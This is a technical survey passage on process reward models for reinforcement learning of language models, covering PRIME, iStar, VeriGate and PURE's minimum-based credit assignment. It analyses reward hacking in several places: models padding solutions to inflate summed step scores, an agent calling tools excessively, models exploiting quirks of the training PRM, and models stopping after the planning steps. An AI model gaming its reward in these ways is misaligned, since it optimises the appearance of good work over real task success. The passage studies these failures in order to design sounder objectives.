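PRIME, a method that Cui and colleagues published in 2025, needs no step labels. It trains a language model on whole solutions and their results, and obtains the smaller rewards from that model's probabilities. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, give the reward for token $y_t$ as

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})},$$

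where $\pi_\phi$ is the learned reward model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model and $\beta$ sets the scale. A token earns a positive reward if the reward model finds it more likely than the reference model does.

These rewards also telescope, and their sum is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the probability ratio for the whole solution. But the potential doesn't return to 0 at the end, so the total is a learned score for the solution and can conflict with the result of the answer check. The total also has no upper limit. If the reward model gives each token of a stock phrase 10 percent more probability than the reference model does, each token adds about 0.095$\beta$ to the total every time the phrase appears. PRIME protects against this mainly by continuing to train the reward model on new solutions. If padded solutions start to fail, the reward model can learn to score padding lower.

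Liu and colleagues argue that rewards for single tokens are too fine-grained for agents that take many actions, because the noise grows with the length of an attempt. Their method, iStar, computes one log-ratio per action as a reward and credits the action with that reward alone, without adding later ones. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, iStar reached a success rate of 86.5 percent, compared with 81.5 percent for PRIME and 80.1 percent for GRPO with only the final reward. The results varied by about 2 points between training runs, so iStar's lead over GRPO is clearer than PRIME's.

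### Summing scores only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* sums later step scores because a PRM can misjudge a step in isolation. It can overrate a step that leads nowhere or underrate one that makes the solution possible. The scores of later steps give further evidence about the earlier one, and adding them smooths out the errors in individual scores.

A simple model shows when this works. Suppose a bad step lowers $n$ scores by $d$ each, and every score has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The sum falls by $nd$, but the standard deviation of its error is only $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$. The ratio of the drop to the error is $\sqrt{n}$ times that of a single score, or four times with 16 scores. If the mistake does not change later scores, as in the counting example, including them only adds noise.

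The method restricts these sums with a gate. It samples eight answers to each problem and checks them. If some are right and some are wrong, training uses ordinary GRPO and ignores the PRM. If all are wrong, GRPO has nothing to learn from, so the method gives each step $j$ the sum of its own and all later scores,

$$c_j = \sum_{k=j}^{n} r_k ,$$

then subtracts the mean of all these sums in the group and divides by their standard deviation. If all eight answers are right, the PRM stays off.

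The table averages results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct over the six reported mathematics benchmarks. One comparison replaces the step-level sums with a single reward per solution, the product of its step scores.

| Training method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO with answer check only | 24.8 |
| Gate and summed scores (the full method) | 27.8 |
| Gate, each step credited with its own score | 25.3 |
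| Summed scores without the gate | 21.7 |
| Gate and product of scores | 26.7 |
| Product of scores without the gate | 10.0 |

Summing improved results by 2.5 points with the gate, but made the model worse than ordinary GRPO without it. The gate also improved the product, bringing it within 1.1 points of the full method. Limiting the PRM's influence therefore mattered more here than the choice between sum and product.

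Accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points for this model and 1.6 for a 7-billion-parameter one. The paper's headline gains of about 20 and 12 percent are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark. More than two thirds of the small model's gain came from AMC, a competition benchmark that, judging by the reported percentages, had only 83 problems.

*VeriGate* also tests for reward hacking by scoring solutions with a second PRM that was not used in training. On a set of very hard problems, solutions from the model trained on the product scored 0.51 with the training PRM but 0.03 with the second one. With the gated sums, the scores were 0.20 and 0.14. Both models solved fewer than 2 percent of the problems, so the result concerns the quality of failed reasoning. The smaller gap with the gated sums suggests that the model learned fewer quirks of the training PRM.

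The gate prevents step scores from overriding the answer check when that check can tell answers apart. But it still relies on the PRM for the hardest problems, where *VeriGate* found that PRM scores match correctness less well. These problems are common, since the small model got no reward on 45.6 percent of MATH problems before training.

The sum can still reward padding in those groups. *VeriGate* proves that adding the same constant to every sum $c_j$ leaves the advantages unchanged, but adding a constant to every step score still favors long solutions. For example, if two wrong solutions have three and ten steps, and every step scores 0.2, then after normalisation the first step has an advantage of about −0.57 in the short solution and 1.80 in the long one. The final step of each has an advantage of −1.25, so the update discourages the model from finishing. The small model's limit of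 512 tokens per answer left little room for padding to develop.

### Phasing out the step scores

Another option is to use step scores early in training and then remove them. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested this in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* on an agent that edits film trailers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates on four kinds of task, from choosing shots to a final edit with sound and transitions. They scored each turn by averaging three judgements from one language model, each −1, 0 or 1. Automatic checks and a different language model graded the finished work.

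The advantage of turn $t$ in attempt $i$ was

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where $A_i^{\text{out}}$ is the GRPO advantage for the finished work, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores at the same turn across attempts. One run kept the weight $\lambda$ at 0.5 throughout. In another, it stayed at 0.5 until update 20, then fell along a cubic curve to 0 at update 30.

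| | Outcome only | Fixed weight | Decayed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (0 to 1) | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Score on final edits | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Tool calls per attempt | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Attempts cut off by a limit (%) | 0.3 | 44.1 | 6.2 |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often ran out of turns or text before submitting any work. Decaying the weight largely prevented this and gave the best overall score. The benefit was greatest on final edits, the longest task, where the untrained model's attempts mixed good and bad turns most. On the other three tasks, the decayed run scored about the same on average as training on the outcome alone.

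The fixed-weight run also suggests that stopping scores from accumulating may not be enough. Zhao and colleagues credited each turn with its own score and did not add the scores of later turns, yet the agent still learned to inspect footage too much. Inspecting footage is useful, and the judge rewarded it at each turn, but the turn scores did not reflect the need to finish in time.

*VeriGate* tested several constant weights for adding the answer reward to the step scores on every problem and found no consistent benefit with any of them. Decaying the weight on the step scores to zero at least ensures that the last updates reward only the outcome. However, someone has to decide when the decay begins, and Zhao and colleagues chose their window after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong. They trained each version with a single random seed, so it is unclear how well the same schedule would work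 in another run. The model may also keep habits it learned early in training. Twenty updates after the step scores were removed, the agent still made nearly twice as many tool calls as the one trained only on outcomes.

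## How does training on the minimum step score work?

PURE (Process sUpervised Reinforcement lEarning) replaces the sum of step scores with the lowest step score. Cheng and colleagues released the code and trained models in February 2025 and a paper in April, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year. Most of the method is a small change to the scores before ordinary reinforcement learning code adds them up.

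### From choosing solutions to training on them

The case for PURE starts from the common practice of picking the finished solution whose lowest step score is highest. Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that this beats a majority vote, and they argue that training should therefore maximise the same quantity:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\min(r_1, \dots, r_n)\big].$$

The expectation is over the problems and over the steps that the model samples.

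People also rank solutions by the product of the step scores. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) explained in a February blog post that they chose the minimum because the product works poorly with negative scores and long solutions.

### Which steps receive the minimum

The objective gives one number per solution, but training needs a return for every step. Let $w$ be the position of the worst step, the one with the lowest score. PURE sets

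$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_w & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

In the counting example, the worst step is the wrong count in step 3.

| Step | Score | Sum-form return | Min-form return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Steps 1 and 2 are correct, yet they get the same return as the mistake. Cheng and colleagues justify this by noting that the earlier steps are part of the text that led the model to write the worst step. Training on whether the final answer is correct has a similar effect, since a wrong answer makes the model less likely to write every step of that solution.

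The later steps get 0 because they don't contribute to the minimum. Step 4 could score 0.5 or 0.9 and the lowest score would still be −0.6. Cheng and colleagues argue for both parts of the rule in words but do not derive it from the gradient of the objective.

With the minimum, good steps can no longer make up for a bad one. Suppose again that the wrong count, scored −0.6, leads to four more steps scored 0.5 each, while a correct count scored 0.8 leads straight to an answer scored 0.4. The sum gave the wrong count a return of 1.4 and the correct one 1.2. With the minimum, the returns are −0.6 and 0.4, so the correct count now has the higher return.

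### Getting a minimum from code that adds

Cheng and colleagues implement the rule by transforming the scores:

$$r_t^* = \frac{e^{-r_t/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}} \; r_t .$$

The fraction is the weight of step $t$. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the transformed scores add up to a weighted average of the original scores. Lower scores get larger weights, which makes this average a soft minimum. The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the lowest score dominates.

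As $T$ approaches 0, the weight of the worst step, $w$, approaches 1 and every other weight approaches 0 (assuming no ties). In this limit, the transformed scores are $r_w$ at step $w$ and 0 everywhere else. Ordinary code then computes each step's return by adding the transformed scores from that step to the end. The return is therefore $r_w$ for every step up to and including $w$ and 0 for every later step, which is PURE's return rule.

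The match requires a discount factor of 1. With a smaller factor, steps further before the worst step would receive a smaller share of its score. The program also has to wait for the full solution before transforming any score, because each weight depends on all the scores.

Here is the counting example at two temperatures.

| Step | Score | Weight, T = 0.1 | Return, T = 0.1 | Weight, T = 1 | Return, T = 1 |
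|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.00 | −0.60 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.00 | −0.60 | 0.12 | −0.04 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.6 | 1.00 | −0.60 | 0.45 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

At $T = 0.1$, step 3 has 99.99 percent of the weight, and the returns match the exact rule to two decimals. At $T = 1$, step 3 has less than half the weight, and the flawed solution as a whole gets +0.05, a mild reward, before any baseline is subtracted. Step 4, which builds on the wrong count, gets the highest return.

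A step that scores $\Delta$ above the worst one has $e^{-\Delta/T}$ times the worst step's weight, so the weighting depends on the gap between scores relative to the temperature $T$. At $T = 0.1$, a step with a gap of 0.5 has less than 1 percent of the worst step's weight. At $T = 1$, even a step with the largest possible gap on a scale from −1 to 1 has 14 percent, so the other steps always contribute.

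The same weighting can help train a PRM. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses a softmax-weighted sum to learn step scores from final answers alone. The resulting PRMs still do worse than those trained on human step labels.

### The temperature in the figure and in training

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the method with the complex-number solution, which has three planning steps followed by six solving steps. Their figure uses $T = 1$, but their training runs used $T = 0.1$, which changes what the example shows. The returns for $T = 0.1$ below come from applying the transform to the same scores.

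| Step | Kind | Score | Return, T = 1 | Return, T = 0.1 | Exact minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking | 0.97 | −0.14 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 2 | Thinking | 0.75 | −0.19 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 3 | Thinking | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 4 | Solving | 0.90 | −0.27 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 5 | Solving | −0.53 | −0.32 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 6 | Solving | 0.70 | −0.21 | −0.58 | −0.70 |
| 7 | Solving | −0.70 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.70 |
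| 8 | Solving | −0.22 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 9 | Solving | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0 |

Cheng and colleagues point out that the largest reduction falls on step 5, the first incorrect step, which is true at $T = 1$. At the temperature they trained with, however, steps 1 to 5 all have a return of −0.66, so the sound planning steps are penalised as heavily as the first error. The returns for these steps are negative at both temperatures, whereas the sum gave the three planning steps positive returns.

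When scores lie close together, the soft minimum at $T = 0.1$ no longer approximates the exact minimum well. *PURE's PRM based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B*, the download page for the PRM, includes a worked problem about pink and white flamingos. In step 2, the sample solution counts six repainted flamingos as both pink and white, and it arrives at 30 instead of 24. The PRM scores the steps 0.80, 0.19, −0.06 and 0.08, so it rates the faulty step as barely correct and the next one as barely wrong. The plain sum is 1.00. The soft minimum is −0.02, compared with an exact minimum of −0.06. The soft minimum is negative, as it should be for a wrong answer, but the update would be tiny.

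When every step of a solution gets the same high score from the PRM, the transform gives early steps more credit than late ones. For example, if ten steps all score 0.9, each has a weight of 0.1 at any temperature, so the first step has a return of 0.9 and the last has a return of 0.09.

A lower temperature does not necessarily train a better model. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 230 steps at each of three temperatures. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 45.6 percent at $T = 0.1$ and 42.8 percent at both 0.01 and 1. This is weak evidence for 0.1, because most of its lead over 0.01 comes from solving about two more problems on each of two benchmarks, AIME24 and AMC23. The table of these results also labels the runs as using a mixture of step scores and verifiable rewards, but all five results at 0.1 match the main results table's figures for step scores alone, so one of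 the labels may be wrong.

### From scores to an update

The scores come from a PRM that Cheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled individual solution steps 1, 0 or −1. In training, 1 and 0 count as correct and −1 as incorrect. After each step, the PRM estimates the probability that the step is correct. The score is this probability minus the probability that the step is incorrect, so a positive score means that the step is more likely correct than incorrect by the PRM's estimate.

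This means the exact minimum is positive only if the PRM accepts every step. The training records in *Logs of PURE* report how often the sign of the soft minimum agrees with the check of the final answer. Anyone training this way can use the same comparison to detect when a PRM's scores stop tracking correctness.

Each transformed score goes on the last token of its step, as usual. Every token in steps 1 to 3 of the counting example therefore has a return of about −0.6, and every later token has about 0. If the problem has a known answer, the solution also earns a verifiable reward.

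PURE treats the two kinds of reward separately when it computes the advantage. Let $v_i$ be the verifiable reward of answer $i$, $G_{i,t}$ the sum of its transformed scores from token $t$ to the end, $K$ the number of answers to the same problem, and $N$ the maximum length of an answer in tokens. With the normalisation written out, the advantage is

$$A_{i,t} = \underbrace{v_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \ne i} v_k}_{\text{final answer}} \; + \; \underbrace{G_{i,t} - \frac{1}{(K-1)N}\sum_{k \ne i}\sum_{l=1}^{N} G_{k,l}}_{\text{step scores}} .$$

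The part for the final answer is ordinary RLOO. The part for the step scores subtracts a token-level baseline, computed from the returns of all tokens in the other answers. A baseline that averaged over steps instead of tokens led the model to write one-step answers. Cheng and colleagues say they divide by the maximum length $N$ instead of each answer's actual length to avoid a length bias. Dividing by $K-1$ averages over the other answers, as RLOO requires. Anyone reimplementing PURE would need the training code to check both divisors, because the code on the PRM's download page covers only the scoring and the transform.

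Dividing by $N$ moves this baseline closer to zero. Cheng and colleagues sampled 8 answers per problem and allowed up to 8,192 tokens in each. Suppose seven of the answers have 800 tokens each, with a return of −0.6 at every token. The baseline for the eighth is then −0.6 × 800/8,192 ≈ −0.06. If the eighth answer has the same returns, its advantage is −0.54, although it is no worse than the rest. Its advantage would be 0 if the sum were divided by the actual length instead.

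The small baseline does not bias the gradient, but it does little to reduce noise. It also affects the steps after the worst one. In this group, their tokens have a return of 0 and an advantage of +0.06, so the update makes them slightly more likely.

The step scores and the answer check can have opposite effects on the update. Suppose a solution's answer is right but its worst step scores −0.6, and ignore the small process baseline. If the other seven answers are wrong, the tokens up to the worst step have an advantage of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If four of the other seven are right, the advantage is 1 − 4/7 − 0.6 ≈ −0.17, and the update makes those tokens less likely even though the answer is right.

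Cheng and colleagues used this formula with step scores only, with verifiable rewards only, and with both. The training set had about 8,000 problems from MATH. In the mixed runs, about 800 had known answers, so the step scores provided the only signal on the other 7,200.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Problems per training step | 64 |
| Answers per problem | 8 |
| Transform temperature | 0.1 |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 |
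| Learning rate with step scores only | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Learning rate with verifiable rewards | 10⁻⁶ |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.001 |

The KL penalty discourages the model from drifting far from where it started. PPO's usual loss then multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clips the ratio to limit how far a batch of answers can move the model (Dong, 2025, *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)*). In PURE's runs, all 512 answers went into a single update, where the old and new probabilities are equal, so the clipping has no effect.

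The transform does not depend on RLOO. Cheng and colleagues also tried it with GRPO, with a learned value model, and with REINFORCE++, which in their version subtracts no baseline. All four methods performed similarly for the first 150 training steps, but REINFORCE++ spiked around step 220. The value model made training slightly steadier over the last 50 steps, but it added about 30 percent to the time spent running and updating the networks. Cheng and colleagues chose RLOO as a compromise between accuracy, time and stability.

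### Returns that stay within the range of one score

Cheng and colleagues claim that PURE stabilises training because its returns stay within the range of a single step score, whereas the range of a sum grows with the number of steps. A soft minimum is a weighted average, so if the scores are between −1 and 1, it is too, for any number of steps. The returns of later steps also stay in this range because each sums only some of the weighted scores. This limits the size of the updates and keeps the step scores on a similar scale to the verifiable reward. A solution full of filler steps, like the one with a summed return of 146.42, could get a return of at most 1.

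The exact minimum gives no reward for padding, since an extra step can only lower it or leave it unchanged. The soft minimum can reward padding slightly. If the model adds 140 filler steps scored 0.12 each to the counting example, the plain sum rises from 1.8 to 18.6. At $T = 0.1$, the soft minimum rises only from −0.60 to −0.53, because each filler step has less than a thousandth of the mistake's weight.

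It is less clear that the minimum stops a model from planning without solving. Pan and colleagues repeat the claim that it does, arguing that one incorrect step sharply lowers the value of the whole solution. In the complex-number example, however, stopping after the three planning steps would give a minimum of 0.75, compared with −0.70 for the full solution. Stopping raises the score by 1.45 under the minimum but by only 0.17 under the sum. Even flawless solving steps could not raise the minimum above 0.75, because one of the planning steps already has that score.

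The min-form return removes the reward for adding more planning steps, and it makes a plan less likely when the solution that follows contains an error. But if the model samples a plan with no solution after it, every step up to the lowest-scoring one gets a positive return. To discourage stopping at the plan, the PRM would have to penalise the missing solution, or a verifiable reward would have to make finishing worthwhile. Suppose a plan alone has a minimum of 0.75 and no verifiable reward, a correct solution has the same minimum and a reward of 1, and a failed attempt has a minimum of −0.70 and no reward. The model then gains from finishing only if its chance of success is above 59 percent.

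## Is the minimum a sound objective for reinforcement learning?

Cheng and colleagues took the minimum from methods for choosing among finished solutions. It suits training only if it is worth maximising and the update increases it. The case for maximising it is fairly good, but PURE's return rule can favour a step that lowers the minimum.

### Many correct steps or no wrong ones

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, compares a chain of reasoning to a production line, where one faulty stage spoils the product. The final result carries less and less information about a step the further back that step lies, so long chains need labels on the steps themselves. Suppose each of $H$ steps has a label $r_t$, which is 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training could then maximise either of two quantities:

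$$J_{\text{add}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\Big], \qquad J_{\text{mult}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{H} r_t\Big].$$

If a correct step is labeled 1 and an incorrect step 0, the expected sum of the labels is the expected number of correct steps. The expected product is the probability that all the steps are correct, because the product is 1 only if every label is 1. If each of 100 steps is independently correct with probability 0.99, the expected number of correct steps is 99, but the probability that all of them are correct is only $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$.

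These numbers alone are not enough to establish Emadi's conclusion that systems trained on the sum learn to write chains that are mostly correct but invalid. If every step has the same success rate $p$, the sum objective is $Hp$ and the minimum objective is $p^H$. Both rise with $p$, so training on the sum would also make flawless chains more likely.

The objectives can conflict only if the model faces a trade-off between them. Suppose it can write ten-step solutions in either of two ways.

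| | Scattered errors | Clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Each step is right with probability 0.9, independently | All ten steps are right with probability 0.6, otherwise only five are |
| Expected number of correct steps | 9 | 8 |
| Probability that all are correct | 0.35 | 0.6 |

The sum favours scattered errors, even though solutions are flawless almost twice as often when errors are clustered. For example, a model might have to choose between a method with many small calculations, any of which could go wrong, and one that either works throughout or fails halfway.

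The average sum of step scores depends only on how often each step is right, not on whether the errors occur in the same solutions, so it can be the same whether few or many solutions are flawless. If solutions average nine correct steps out of ten, every solution could contain one error, or 90 percent could be flawless and the rest wrong at every step.

This range narrows as the model improves. The probability of at least one error cannot exceed the expected number of errors, so

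$$J_{\text{mult}} \ge 1 - (H - J_{\text{add}}).$$

A model that averages 0.05 errors per solution therefore writes flawless solutions at least 95 percent of the time. For a fixed number of steps, the conflict matters most while the model averages about one error or more per solution. Fixing the number of steps also rules out padding, so this argument against the sum is separate from the failures that Gao and colleagues observed.

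Emadi looked for mostly correct but invalid chains among 50 language-model solutions to GSM8K problems. An automated check rated each step by whether its arithmetic was consistent, so it could not detect errors in setting up the problem or extracting the final answer. Eight solutions had a wrong final answer even though the check accepted at least 80 percent of their steps. In six of them it accepted every step, so the minimum and the product would also have given them perfect scores. In the other two, the minimum would have revealed a rejected step that the average largely hid. Emadi calls the results illustrative because the check is imperfect.

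### How the minimum differs from the product

If correct steps are labelled 1 and incorrect steps 0, the minimum and the product of the labels are both 1 when every step is correct and 0 otherwise. Maximising the expected minimum therefore maximises the probability that every step is correct. This is the best argument for the minimum as an objective, but it holds exactly only for binary labels.

A PRM gives probabilities instead, and then the two rules can disagree.

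| Probabilities that the steps are correct | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Ten steps at 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.03 |

The minimum favours the second solution because it ignores how many weak steps there are. The product favours the first by a wide margin.

Whether the minimum or the product is closer to the probability that a solution is flawless depends on how the possible errors are related. The minimum is an upper bound, because a solution cannot be more likely to be flawless than its weakest step is to be correct. It is exact if the other steps can be wrong only when the weakest one is. The product is exact if the errors are independent.

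A PRM's scores for different steps are often correlated. If it gives step 2 a low score because of a formula, it may also give a lower score to every later step that uses the formula. The product then counts the uncertainty about that formula several times, while the minimum counts it once. But if the steps contain ten unrelated calculations, the minimum greatly overstates the chance that all are right.

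PURE's scale does not change this comparison. A step that is correct with probability $p$ scores $2p - 1$, so the step with the lowest probability also has the lowest score, and models rank in the same order by expected minimum on either scale.

### A signal that fades with length

The probability of a flawless solution may be the right objective and still be hard to train on. Emadi shows this with the model in which every step has the same success rate $p$. The gradients of the two objectives are

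$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{add}} = H\,\nabla_\theta p, \qquad \nabla_\theta J_{\text{mult}} = H p^{H-1}\,\nabla_\theta p.$$

The second gradient has an extra factor of $p^{H-1}$. For 100 steps with a success rate of 0.95, this factor is $0.95^{99} \approx 0.006$, so the gradient is about 160 times smaller than the sum's. Emadi calls this effect gradient decay. It is worst for long solutions and for models that still make many mistakes.

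A higher learning rate could compensate if the exact gradient were available. In practice, training estimates the gradient from samples, and only about 0.6 percent of the solutions in this example are flawless. A group of eight answers has less than a 5 percent chance of containing a flawless one. In every other group, the product of the 0/1 labels is 0 for all eight answers, and so is their minimum, so RLOO and GRPO get no learning signal.

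Graded scores make the minimum easier to learn from. Two failed solutions may have lowest scores of −0.9 and −0.3, and training can favour the second even though both are wrong. If the weakest step's score rises by 0.1 and the step is still the weakest, the minimum also rises by 0.1, however many other steps there are. The product instead multiplies the improvement by the other steps' probabilities, so in the solution with ten steps at 0.7, raising one step to 0.8 adds only 0.004.

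The same change leaves the minimum at 0.7, because nine steps still have that score. The minimum gives a strong signal about one step but no direct signal about how to improve the others. The worst step varies between samples, so training can still address many kinds of error over time, but each solution provides less information than its number of scores suggests.

Emadi's proposed remedy is a curriculum that moves from the sum to the product during training:

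$$J_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,J_{\text{add}} + \lambda\,J_{\text{mult}}.$$

Training starts with $\lambda$ near 0 and increases it as the model improves. Emadi proves that the mixed objective keeps at least a fraction $c$ of the sum's gradient if $\lambda \le 1 - c$. Keeping at least half, for example, requires $\lambda \le 0.5$. The proof assumes that the gradients of the two objectives do not point in opposing directions, so it does not cover the cases where the objectives conflict most.

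In the example with scattered and clustered errors, the curriculum may have to raise $\lambda$ above about 0.8 before the mixed objective favours clustered errors. The sum favours scattered errors by one whole step, which outweighs a difference of 0.25 in probability at lower values of $\lambda$. Above 0.8, the gradient that Emadi's result guarantees is less than 20 percent of the sum's gradient. The actual gradient may be much larger if the model is already accurate. At a success rate of 0.999 per step, switching completely to the product would keep about 91 percent of the gradient over 100 steps.

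Emadi does not test the curriculum in a training run. For a language model, the early phase could be the dangerous one, because the model can increase a sum by padding. A model did this within one epoch in the experiment by Gao and colleagues.

### Why the usual recursion breaks

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate values with the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a state in terms of the value of the next one. Without discounting, it is

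$$v(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + v(s_{t+1})\big].$$

This works because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so an algorithm can summarise everything after the next step by one number, the average future return, and add it to the immediate reward.

This shortcut doesn't work for the minimum. Suppose the current step scores 0.5, and the lowest later score will be either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The minimum of the whole solution is then either 0 or 0.5, which averages 0.25. If the algorithm instead averages the two possible later scores first, it gets 0.5, and taking the minimum of that and the current score gives 0.5, twice the correct value. Averaging first can never make the estimate too low, so any error makes uncertain futures look better than they are.

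van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, study recursions that replace the addition with another function of the reward and the next value. They prove that many of these still converge to definite values. Convergence does not guarantee that the values are the expected minimum, or any other quantity one had in mind, because the recursion itself defines them. Randomness can also affect such values in unexpected ways. In one example, a learner may prefer a certain value of 1 to a gamble with an average value of 2, because the recursion shrinks large values more than small ones.

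Researchers first encountered the problem when using the maximum instead of the minimum. *Maximum Reward Formulation in Reinforcement Learning* (Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues, 2020) addresses the search for drug molecules, where only the best molecule found along the way matters. Its recursion takes the larger of the current reward and the expected best later reward. On a small grid with gold mines, an ordinary learner chose a route with a total reward of 27.5, while a learner using this recursion chose one with a total of 26.8 that included the most valuable mine, worth 9.

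Each move on that grid always has the same result, so averaging does no harm. Cui and Yu showed in 2023 that methods of this kind are guaranteed to find the best policy only in such deterministic settings. They also applied the approach to the minimum, to route data through a network where the slowest link limits the whole path.

Writing a solution is deterministic in this sense because each step extends the text, so a learner could use the simple recursion to find the single best continuation. But policy-gradient training depends on the model's average performance when it samples its steps, and the simple recursion gives the wrong value for that average. PURE with RLOO avoids this problem by computing returns from complete solutions, without a recursion.

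### Keeping track of the lowest score

Even with the averages in the right order, the best next action can depend on rewards the agent has already received. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a two-step example in which the agent aims to maximise the expected minimum of two rewards. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The agent then chooses between a safe action, which gives a reward of 0, and a risky one, which gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

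| First reward | Expected minimum, safe action | Expected minimum, gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.1 |

After a first reward of 1, the gamble is better, because the safe action would certainly lower the minimum to 0. After −1, the minimum cannot rise, so the agent should avoid the risk of −2. An agent that remembers the first reward can choose correctly in both cases and average −0.15. Cui and Yu's method does not keep this information. According to Nägele and colleagues, it always chooses the safe action and averages −0.5.

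Missing information explains only part of that gap. An agent with no memory could always gamble and average −0.2. For the older method, Nägele and colleagues report action values of 0 for the safe action and −0.2 for the gamble. These values match a calculation that treats the end of the process as an extra reward of 0, so that winning 1 counts for no more than 0. On this reading, the extra zero accounts for 0.30 of the gap and the missing memory for 0.05.

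The solution proposed by Nägele and colleagues is to add the running minimum to the state and to reward only changes in it. Let $h_t$ be the lowest score before step $t$. The new rewards are

$$r'_1 = r_1, \qquad r'_t = \min(0,\ r_t - h_t) \quad \text{for } t > 1.$$

After the first step, a step that lowers the minimum score so far gets the size of the drop as a negative reward, and any other step gets 0. The rewards telescope, so they sum to exactly the minimum. In the counting example, these rewards give the following returns.

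| Step | Score | Running minimum before the step | New reward | Return from new rewards | PURE's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | none | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.6 | 0.7 | −1.3 | −1.3 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nägele and colleagues prove that the expected sum of the new rewards equals the original objective for every policy. The ordinary Bellman equation and the guarantees for standard algorithms therefore apply again. The same approach works for the maximum, the mean, the product and many other functions, although some require the agent to store more than one number. Veviurko and colleagues had independently extended the state in a similar way for the maximum.

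If the PRM always gives the same score to the same text, the earlier steps of a solution determine the running minimum, so only the rewards have to change. This is not true of a PRM that samples a written judgement, because it could score the same step differently on another attempt.

The information may still be hard to use, because the model's input includes its earlier steps but not their scores. The model has to infer the minimum so far from the text. If training uses a separate value model, adding that minimum to its input could make the value easier to predict.

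Nägele and colleagues tested their method outside language modelling. In one experiment, an agent had to land a simulated spacecraft while limiting its highest speed, which is equivalent to maximising the minimum of the negative speeds. Training on the highest speed gave a better trade-off between speed and the other landing goals than training on a sum of squared speeds.

The result was less encouraging in an investment experiment, where the objective was the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation. An agent trained on the exact ratio achieved 13.33 in the training years, compared with 10.51 for one trained on a standard approximation that can be summed. In later test years, the two agents achieved 0.51 and 0.53, which was not a significant difference. Optimising the exact objective had mainly improved the fit to the training data.

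### Where PURE's return rule needs a zero

PURE's return rule sets the return to the minimum step score for every step up to the worst one, and to 0 for later steps. Cheng and colleagues present this rule as a way to maximise the expected minimum. The check below, which is not in their paper, applies it to a two-step solution whose first step scores 0.5 and compares three possible second steps.

| Score of second step | Minimum of the solution | PURE's return for second step | Running-minimum reward |
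|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

If the first step scores 0.5, a second step that scores 0.9 leaves the minimum unchanged, while one that scores 0.2 lowers it to 0.2. Yet PURE gives the better second step a return of 0 and the worse one a return of 0.2. The running-minimum reward ranks them correctly, giving 0 to the better step and −0.3 to the worse one.

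A baseline does not correct this, because it subtracts the same amount from both returns. If the model chooses these two steps equally often, the value at that point is 0.1. The better step then has an advantage of −0.1 and the worse one +0.1, so the update at this step lowers the expected minimum. The soft minimum behaves the same way. At PURE's training temperature of 0.1, the second step's return is about 0.02 if it scores 0.9 and 0.19 if it scores 0.2.

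The order is right if the bad step scores below zero. For example, a second step scored −0.4 has a return of −0.4, which is worse than the return of 0 for a step scored 0.9.

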